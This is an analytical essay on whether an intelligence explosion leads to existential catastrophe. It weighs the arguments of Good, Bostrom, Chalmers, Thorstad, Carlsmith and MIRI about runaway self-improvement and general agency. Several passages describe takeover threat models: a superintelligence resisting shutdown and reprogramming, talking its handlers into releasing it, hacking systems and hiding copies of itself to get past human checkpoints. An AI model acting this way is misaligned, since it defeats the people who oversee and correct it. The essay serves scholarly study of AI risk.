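# The intelligence explosion in arguments for existential risk, and whether a superintelligent machine would be a general agent

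## The argument from an intelligence explosion to existential catastrophe

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, so that years of progress happen in months or less. People who expect one usually expect it to end in a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive skills. Some also think this machine would pursue its own goals across the whole world, that people could not stop it, and that the outcome could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

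In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" in a demanding sense that excluded the chess computer Deep Blue, because it was smart in only one narrow domain. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community. They can do things no individual could, but they are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

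An agent is a system that represents its surroundings and acts on them to bring about some result. A chess program is a specialised agent, because its goals direct its behaviour only on the chessboard. A general agent is able and disposed to act in many different kinds of situation, as a person can both book a flight and settle a quarrel. Writers on existential risk commonly assume that a superintelligent machine would be a general agent, as Jebari and Lundborg (2020) observe in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*. This assumption is different from the claim that self-improvement would run away, though the two are easily confused, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

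### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The classic statement of the intelligence explosion is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

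Quotations of the passage tend to omit that last condition. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* leaves it out, while Gizmodo includes it. Good was hardly an alarmist in 1965, though. He opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, and declined to guess what principles they would use.

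The fear of losing control to machines is older than Good's 1965 paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought it probable that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Good's loop produces a machine that is superb at designing machines, but that skill alone gives it no reason to take control of anything, so the full argument has to supply one.

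### The six steps

1. *People build a machine at least as good as they are at designing AI.* Good got this from his definition of ultraintelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has a version for machines that merely equal humans: AI research is one of the things humans can do, so a machine that can do everything humans can do can also do AI research. Without such a machine, human researchers go on setting the pace and the loop never closes.

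2. *Improvements compound until there is a superintelligence.* Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, restates Good's thesis as a chain in which each version of an AI builds a smarter one. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to improve its successors through better hardware and through changes to its own source code, and thought the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. If improvements fail to compound, superintelligence may still arrive, but people get time to notice trouble and correct it.

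3. *The superintelligence is a general agent.* In 2003 Bostrom gave this two sentences. Specialised superintelligences that think only about a restricted set of problems may be feasible, he wrote, but a general one could take initiative and make its own plans, so "autonomous agent" may describe it better than "tool". (He has also held that agency can emerge spontaneously in systems that nobody designed as agents.) Take this step away and what remains is an extraordinarily capable instrument, with no goals of its own for the rest of the argument to work on.

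4. *Its goals conflict with human interests.* The bluntest case for this is MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California that studies AI risk. If the goals turned out well, the machine's power would be good news, and on Bostrom's account lasting good news: a machine with a friendly top goal would not rewrite itself into an unfriendly one, since that would defeat the goal it has.

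5. *Those goals lead it to seek resources and resist interference.* Stephen Omohundro argued this in two papers from 2008, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into a general thesis. A machine with peculiar goals and no use for more resources could be a harmless eccentric.

6. *People cannot stop it.* Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well be unrivalled and able to thwart any attempt to block its top goal. Even one confined to an isolated computer, with only a text interface to the world, might persuade its handlers to release it. If people can stop it, they switch it off, and the episode goes down as an accident.

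### Why paperclips would threaten anyone

Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. In the example, a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

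Two theses in Bostrom's 2012 paper explain how such a machine is possible and why it would be dangerous. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A search for the best plan can serve any end, so the machine could keep improving at metallurgy, negotiation and rocketry and use all of these skills to make paperclips.

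One objection is that a highly intelligent machine would realize that making paperclips is not worthwhile. Bostrom gives two replies. The first draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never motivate anyone and that action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, knowledge alone will never replace one goal with another. The second is that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. Suppose there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them. A machine could still reason flawlessly about how to achieve its goals while lacking the ability to grasp those facts. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it leaves open which goals a real machine would probably have and how hard it would be for engineers to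 install a particular one.

The argument that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. Bostrom lists five such means, and a paperclip maximiser would have reason to seek all of them. It will make more paperclips if it keeps running and keeps paperclips as its goal, so it has reason to avoid both shutdown and reprogramming. Better reasoning, better technology, and more matter and energy would also raise its output. Human beings are both a possible threat to such a machine and a physical resource for it.

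A modest goal would not necessarily stop an agent from seeking more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification, as long as no other action had a higher expected score. But he adds that an agent without easy ways of acquiring resources may not find expansion worthwhile, and that one facing rivals of similar power has strategic reasons for restraint that nobody yet understands well.

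In stating the thesis, he also infers that because certain means would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats these as separate claims and adds a third, which the argument for catastrophe needs: that agents will pursue such means far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The paperclip maximiser is a clean example for the argument because it has no comparable values to weigh against paperclips.

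### How the general agent gets in without an argument

Both theses are about agents. Bostrom pictures intelligence and motivation as the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible intelligent agent, so the graph leaves out highly intelligent systems that are not agents. He has some reason to leave them out, because much of the field defines intelligence in a way that also excludes them.

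Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, compared some seventy definitions and identified three common features. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with its environment, it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combine these features in a short definition, on which intelligence is how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Nine of the eighteen definitions they collected from AI researchers use the word "goal", compared with two of the thirty-five from psychologists. Lewis Terman, for instance, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, like Legg and Hutter, refers to goals, counting behaviour as intelligent when it is complex and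 "conducive to reaching goals".

It is reasonable to define it this way because, as *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* points out, an agent with no objective would never show its intelligence in anything observable. A test therefore has to supply an objective, and Legg and Hutter's mathematical version does so with a reward signal. It adds up the reward the agent can expect to collect in every environment of a very large class, giving more weight to the simpler environments.

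Under that definition, anyone who grants that a superintelligence will exist has already granted a machine that is extremely good at achieving goals in a very wide range of environments, which is most of what "general agent" means. No separate premise seems necessary. Strictly, though, the definition covers only what the machine is *able* to do. The score measures how well a system does once somebody has given it a reward to collect, not whether it would be *disposed* to act in all those environments without one.

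Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats agency as a separate property from intelligence. By "intelligence" he means being good at things like planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and a footnote excludes broader notions such as "achieving objectives". The systems that worry him have advanced capabilities, but they also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world that represent fairly accurately what gaining power over humans would lead to. He gives a separate argument, based on incentives, for expecting people to build systems with all of these properties.

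### An explosion without a general agent, and the reverse

Once agency is a separate property, it can come apart from runaway improvement in both directions.

The intelligence explosion Good described requires AI systems to do the work of improving AI, but that work does not have to involve a single machine with goals for the world at large. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three feedback loops. AI can improve AI software, improve the design of chips, and increase the number of chips, in the extreme case with robots that mine the materials, build the factories and run them. Runaway progress would still be possible if a separate program did each of these jobs, was superhuman at its own task and did nothing else, with people passing the results along.

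That world would still have many dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, as one challenge among many. Whoever controls superintelligence could also seize power, and new technologies could make bioweapons or drone swarms easier to obtain. But these other dangers depend on human decisions and do not involve a machine with goals of its own.

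The reverse case is a general agent that arrives slowly, through ordinary engineering. Carlsmith's argument works in that case. Its first premises are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build capable, strategically aware systems that can plan, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. The next is that systems that seek power in unintended ways will be much easier to build than systems that don't, while still looking attractive enough to deploy. The remaining premises are that some of those deployed will do great damage by seeking power, that this will scale up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. None of the premises involves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Carlsmith acknowledges that some people consider a sudden take-off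 essential to the worry, but says that he does not. Thorstad's 2026 restatement follows Carlsmith's premises closely and does not include an intelligence explosion either.

So if we found that AI had doubled the speed of AI research, we still would not know whether the resulting systems had goals of their own. And a machine that pursued its own goals in every area of life might improve no faster than cars do.

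### The argument in 2025

The argument's current form concerns the kind of AI that companies now build, and it uses a few technical terms. A language model is a neural network, essentially a huge collection of adjustable numbers, that predicts the next piece of a text, which lets it write, answer questions and produce code. Training automatically adjusts those numbers until the network's outputs score well. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things and receives a numerical reward, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned more reward. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes the learner as an agent trying to maximise its reward by finding out how its environment works. When the reward reflects how highly human raters would score an answer, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

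MIRI published *The problem* (2025) on its website in February and on the forum LessWrong in August. It begins by arguing that AI progress won't stop at the human level. The program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying every human in three days. MIRI also argues that because AI is digital, it can modify itself far faster than people can, which may start Good's feedback loop. MIRI's argument depends less on the explosion than Good's did, since MIRI thinks that machines would quickly surpass human ability in science and engineering even without the loop, as they have in many narrower fields.

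MIRI does argue for agency, on the grounds that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. By this it means persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, which doesn't require feelings or human-like desires. MIRI reasons that large projects keep running into unexpected problems, so a machine that finishes them must have both general skills for getting round obstacles and a disposition to persist. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its tactics at once when an opponent interferes but never changes its aim. MIRI concedes that Stockfish is not a superintelligence, and claims only that goal-orientation is very close to necessary for superintelligence.

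MIRI says that developers "grow" an AI through training rather than designing it, and so cannot choose its goals. It compares this to natural selection, which optimised humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures that like sweet and fatty food, a taste that once led them to good nutrition and now draws them to junk food. A machine whose goals went astray in a similar way would still have uses for the sunlight, water and matter that people live on. To convey how hard it would be to stop, MIRI suggests imagining, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans and so get through about two hundred years of thinking every week. The institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent without an aggressive policy response, and they want governments to halt progress toward superintelligence.

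Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, made the same case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us*, published on 16 September 2025, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). A critical article, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), places the book in a direct line from Good and Bostrom, with an argument that runs from explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. The book's online supplement states the middle steps more carefully. There, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Skilled predictors converge because there is only one reality to check their predictions against. Steering means bringing about a chosen outcome, and equally skilled agents can choose different outcomes, as when two equally skilled generals fight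 on opposite sides. More training makes a machine's predictions more accurate but doesn't determine which outcomes it steers toward, which is the orthogonality thesis in the language of machine learning.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the possibility of a superintelligence that only predicts and never steers. They argue that predicting the physical world well sometimes requires new theories, and developing those theories requires experiments. An experimenter who discovers halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets has to change the plan and get them. They count even choosing what to think about next as a kind of steering. They conclude that a good enough predictor is already pursuing longer-term goals.

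*Instrumental Convergence*, another part of the supplement, argues that a superintelligence would need survival and resources for almost any goal, just as nearly all drivers have to stop for fuel wherever they are going. It need not hate anyone to be dangerous, because it would be indifferent to people. The authors do not claim to know exactly how people would lose. They compare the conflict to a game against the chess engine Stockfish, in which they could not predict its individual moves but could easily predict the winner.

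## Philosophical arguments about runaway self-improvement

I. J. Good thought in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines than people can. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned this claim into a formal argument, so that anyone who disagreed would have to say which premise was false.

### Chalmers's argument

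Chalmers argues that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human, that AI more intelligent than any human will come soon after, and that superintelligence will come soon after that. He defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the smartest human in intelligence by at least as much as the smartest human exceeds a mouse. By "soon after" he means within decades, and the whole process may take centuries. He adds the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research, or a machine with no motivation to build a successor.

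Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it faster. His 2012 reply to critics, also called *The Singularity*, put less weight on evolution, partly because Carl Shulman and Bostrom had pointed out that intelligence may evolve so rarely that humans are a fluke, and that only beings produced by such a fluke would be around to draw conclusions from it.

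Chalmers's argument for AI beyond the human level relies on "extendible" methods, which are ways of producing intelligence that people can easily improve. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation has a similar drawback, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Machine learning looks much more extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

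The last step of the argument, to superintelligence, comes from Good. Suppose a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers and also 10 percent better at designing machines. It can then build a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. The successor can do the same, and after enough generations there is a superintelligence. This assumes that whenever a system becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing other intelligent systems improves by at least the same proportion. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, and most of the philosophical dispute is about whether it is true.

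### Steady gains and shrinking gains

A small change in this assumption makes a large difference. Suppose the first machine scores 1 on some scale of ability and each generation scores 10 percent higher than the last. The tenth successor scores about 2.6, the forty-ninth passes 100, and the scores keep rising without limit.

If each gain is instead a tenth smaller than the last (10 percent, 9 percent, 8.1 percent and so on), the tenth successor scores about 1.9. Ability levels off at about 2.65 times the start because the later gains are too small to add up to much. Gains shrink faster in Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, where they halve each time (10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on) and ability levels off at about 1.2 times the start. Ability can also grow without limit and still not explode. If the second gain is half of the original 10 percent, the third is a third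 of it, the fourth is a quarter of it and so on, ability grows forever but takes about 600 generations to double.

Faster generations don't raise the ceiling. Chalmers separates an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which he illustrates with a 1996 calculation by Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as experienced by the machines doing the work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would end the process long before that. A machine lineage with shrinking gains could run through all its generations in those four years and still stop at 2.65. Speed would still be very valuable. In his reply, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks it would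 be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, even if not as far as we are above mice.

Chalmers's argument requires proportional gains in only one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundredfold improvement, gains of 10 percent per generation would reach it in 49 generations.

He argues briefly for the proportionality thesis, on the grounds that a modest difference in design ability can make a huge difference to what gets designed. Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. He also reports a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there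 would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10 percent better does not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and because brains have limits. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish an explosion, and the argument also requires that designing AI differ from teaching in a relevant way.

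### An explosion in one ability

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing that could explode. Chalmers therefore restates the argument without that assumption. His version needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create still better ones. Other abilities will explode too if they increase along with it. Whether they do is a separate question for each ability, and Chalmers finds it more plausible for science than for happiness or wisdom.

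An explosion of this kind need not produce a general agent. Chalmers discusses AI that answers questions or carries out assigned tasks but has no goals of its own. He suspects such systems would be limited, and that people would eventually build autonomous ones anyway, if only by simulating brains. He then assumes for the rest of the paper that AI systems have goals and preferences, and admits that this may be "a sort of anthropomorphism".

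Chalmers thinks motivation is the most likely obstacle to an explosion, because people may choose not to build the machines, or the machines may choose not to build successors. He thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle that doesn't depend on anyone's choices.

### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replaced the sequence of generations with a continuous rate of improvement. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes his formula as

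dI/dt = O / R

where I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is how fast it rises. O is "optimisation power", the amount of design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality. R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort each further unit of intelligence costs.

In an intelligence explosion the system does its own design work, so O rises with I. The outcome then depends on R:

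- If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest.
- If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. Bostrom considers the case in which doubling the system's intelligence halves its recalcitrance. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and heads for infinity at 18 months.
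- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out. Benthall writes this as dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d), which approaches the constant a/c as I grows. Intelligence goes up by about the same amount every year and nothing explodes.

The formula is useful because it separates a system's skill as a designer from the difficulty of the remaining improvements, which are easy to confuse. A system can become a much better designer and still improve more slowly if that difficulty grows even faster than its skill. But neither O nor R has units, as Benthall complains, so nobody can look up their values.

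### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he rejects the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's fate. He gives five reasons for doubt.

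**The claim is extraordinary.** Even exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Defenders therefore tend to assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and Thorstad wants very strong evidence for that assumption. He cites a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth to infinity by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations later projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion.

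Stronger claims need more evidence, though. Bostrom, who expected the passage to superintelligence to take between minutes and a few years, needs a lot. Chalmers needs less, since he allows centuries and a limited number of generations. The claim that an explosion would squeeze a decade of progress into a year and then stop would need less still.

**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold. He argues that using machines as researchers won't help, because the problems are harder no matter who works on them.

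This argument leaves out growth in research effort, as the chip example also shows. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, throughout that eighteenfold fall because they kept adding people and money. In an intelligence explosion, progress would itself supply more and better researchers. For the argument to work, the difficulty of finding new ideas must therefore grow faster than the supply of research. Estimates of the returns to research effort are meant to measure whether it does. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion already allow for falling research productivity.

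If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects many such bottlenecks, since better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and some algorithms may already be close to the best possible. This seems right as an argument against infinite growth, but weaker against an explosion in the ordinary sense, because research that ran ten times faster would still make ten years of progress in one.

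**Physics sets limits.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, they produce more heat than engineers can easily remove, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physical limits exist but replies that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to them, so there may be a lot of room above the human level. A weaker version of Thorstad's point still holds: each technology reaches its own limit long before the ultimate one, and finding a replacement takes time.

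**Intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power.** Thorstad cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, performance improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but that few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

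This is his most interesting evidence, but part of it depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, which is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as many points, whether the two are grandmasters or beginners. So a program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Chalmers had noticed the general problem, writing that if his own argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. An explosion depends on how quickly gains in ability translate into further gains in the ability to design AI, and neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure that.

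### How well the positive arguments hold up

Thorstad then objects that Chalmers, in arguing for an explosion, supports a claim about many generations with a single observation, the difference between Turing and an average person. That observation comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available and diminishing returns were least likely to show. Thorstad adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they didn't design computers. And Turing's computers had no obvious ability to design anything, so the example doesn't include even one full cycle of self-improvement.

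Chalmers has a partial answer. His restated argument applies to any self-amplifying ability, so it can refer only to design ability rather than general intelligence, and it needs the gains to last for only a limited number of generations. But Thorstad is right that the Turing example is no evidence that they would last even that long. Chalmers came close to saying so in 2012, when he wrote that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and that he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it.

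Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad accepts three of them as plausible ways to improve AI: refining the first simulated brain, training a system on much more material (Bostrom's example is the Library of Congress), and running it on more or faster hardware. But he sees no reason to think any of them would keep working long enough to produce a superintelligence. The other two reasons are that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, and that a system might cross a threshold of general reasoning and begin to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad says these two just restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

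He also challenges the history behind Bostrom's fastest scenario. Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every eighteen months under roughly constant design effort, a rate he considers roughly in line with Moore's law plus better software. Each doubling is larger than the last in absolute terms, so constant effort would mean that improvement was getting easier. But chip research took about eighteen times more effort by the end of the period, so improvement was getting harder. This objection looks decisive against using Moore's law to support hyperbolic growth.

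This argument doesn't rule out every fast scenario, because the speed of improvement depends on optimisation power as well as recalcitrance. In *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the forum LessWrong, one participant also finds the case for low recalcitrance weak, and concludes that an argument for fast growth has to rest on a huge increase in optimisation power. That kind of argument is more promising, because if people could run millions of copies of an AI researcher, design effort would jump even though no individual problem had become easier.

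### Can a machine think its way to better predictions?

Benthall tries to show that recalcitrance would be high by looking at prediction, an ability that an intelligent system can hardly do without. He argues that if a machine can't improve its predictions much by modifying itself, it can't set off an intelligence explosion alone.

He models the machine with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

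P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the "prior", the probability the machine assigned to the hypothesis before it saw the data. P(D|H) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(D) is how probable the data are overall. A machine that follows this rule can make better predictions in four ways. It can calculate the answer more accurately, but only until the calculation is exact. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It can start from a better prior, but the prior is by definition set before the machine has any evidence, so it has no intelligent way to choose a better one. Finally, it can get better data, but to do that it has to interact with the world.

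A machine that has seen only three tosses of a coin can't reliably tell whether the coin is slightly biased. Rewriting its own code won't help, because it needs to see more tosses.

But an upper limit constrains only a machine that is already near it. Existing computers cannot come close to a perfect Bayesian calculation for any complicated problem, so they use approximations, and better algorithms could bring large improvements before reaching the limit. Much useful work also needs little new data. A proof, a faster program or a better chip layout can come from reasoning further from known facts.

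Benthall himself leaves open whether more hardware and data could drive an explosion. He says that their recalcitrance depends on the environment, that he expects it to rise as the easily obtained sources run out, and that his argument is not decisive. *Intelligence explosion*, an article on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, defines the scenario broadly enough to include gains in hardware. Its examples are a machine that uses its abilities to seize all the computing power on the internet, or to work out how proteins fold and then build tiny computers. So Benthall has a reasonable case against a machine that becomes superintelligent by studying its own code without outside resources, but a much weaker one against a machine, or a company full of machines, that can buy chips and run experiments. This fits his practical conclusion that people who control computing hardware and data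 storage may matter more to the future of AI than people who design algorithms.

### Intelligence and techne

Hardware and data belong to a larger category of things outside people's heads that make them capable. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) use "techne" for the general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technological artefacts, and "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity. They point out that human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while human techne has improved enormously. A modern engineer can cross an ocean in hours, which a Roman engineer with an equally good brain could not do.

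They add that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does, and infer that machines would probably overtake human techne over a long period, not in an explosion. Their reasoning seems to be that a wider range takes longer to cross. A machine might surpass a person with a few hand tools long before it surpassed one with a laboratory and a supply chain. On this view, human organisations could keep control of AI.

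In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding points out that machines already help to design better machines. He borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers use computers to design faster chips, which make the computers they use for the next design more powerful. Despite this feedback loop, and although Intel can do things no individual could, its growth slowed as it got larger. Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing software, limits on chip production and energy would soon slow them down. He concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. Growth in the world economy has sped up sharply before, but recent trends make him doubt that it will again.

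Vinding also asks what would happen if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. People could start improving them, but many machines already run at 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so nobody could double their efficiency more than once or twice.

An earlier critic stressed culture, and Chalmers replied that AI can have it too if the machines are built into an environment with bodies, tools and other intelligent systems. A new machine doesn't have to reinvent metallurgy, because it can read the same papers as everyone else and order from the same suppliers. Moreover, Intel's loop always had human engineers in it, whose numbers and thinking speed did not double with each new chip. Good's argument is about what happens when machines without that limit do the engineering.

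The remaining part of the techne argument is a claim about timing. Software that helps write better software could improve quickly, while progress that depends on mines, factories or clinical trials would be slower. An explosion in AI research could therefore happen well before an explosion in what AI can do to the physical world, and the case for catastrophe depends on the second explosion.

### Do both halves of the argument mean the same thing by "intelligence"?

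Vinding complains that people switch between a narrow sense of "intelligence", cognitive ability, and a broad one, the ability to achieve goals in general. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a similar complaint about the whole argument for catastrophe. They reduce it to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. In the first premise, they say, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the full range of human cognitive abilities. In the second, the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. The conclusion doesn't follow if the word changes meaning between the premises, and they argue that at least one premise is false if it doesn't.

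The full range of human abilities includes thinking about ethics and about whether one's goals are worth having. Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose that it will realise it can't win if someone switches it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never realise that killing all humans is bad. It seems arbitrary to assume it can have the first kind of thought but not the second.

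Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but argues that it would have to judge any new goal by the goals it already has. A paperclip maximiser would therefore usually keep its goal, as Bostrom also argued. An exception would be if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopted the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promised a huge number of paperclips if it did. The maximiser would then switch because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

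The Go machine can consider whether killing everyone is bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false, and a superintelligence would probably reject it. Häggström concedes that this reasoning could fail if there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if discovering them compels it to act on them. He is sceptical that all three hold, but he gives them some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. Even if all three held, people might not be safe. Bostrom had already pointed out that if the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a machine that obeyed it might convert human beings into something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

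Häggström is more convincing in this exchange, because general and instrumental intelligence are compatible. A machine can be good at finding means to its ends in every domain, including ethics, in the sense that it can predict what ethicists will say. He proposes to treat all intelligence as instrumental, in the service of some goal, and every machine in his examples already has a fixed final goal that it pursues by any available means. His defence shows that the argument for catastrophe is consistent once such an agent exists, but it gives no reason to think that self-improvement would produce one. His examples also don't cover a system that has become superhuman only at programming.

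### What speed adds to the case for catastrophe

A machine could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion, but an explosion would leave people less time to respond. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess the popular argument that people will have plenty of chances to intervene, which they call the checkpoints argument. According to this argument, a superintelligence could destroy humanity only if people built it, gave up control of the energy and chips it depends on, automated the whole economy, gave it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failed to switch it off. People could prevent the disaster at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker put the argument briefly when he said that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one.

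Swoboda and colleagues put little faith in the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. It could make money on financial markets, hack into systems, persuade people to help it, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to shut it down. They think the decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint. But people would have to recognise that the next system was dangerous and then agree to stop. Recognising the danger is difficult when new abilities appear unexpectedly and developers understand little of how their systems work. As for agreeing to stop, no leading AI company joined when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in 2023. This is weak evidence of how companies would respond to clearer warnings, because it is a single case and the danger was still hypothetical.

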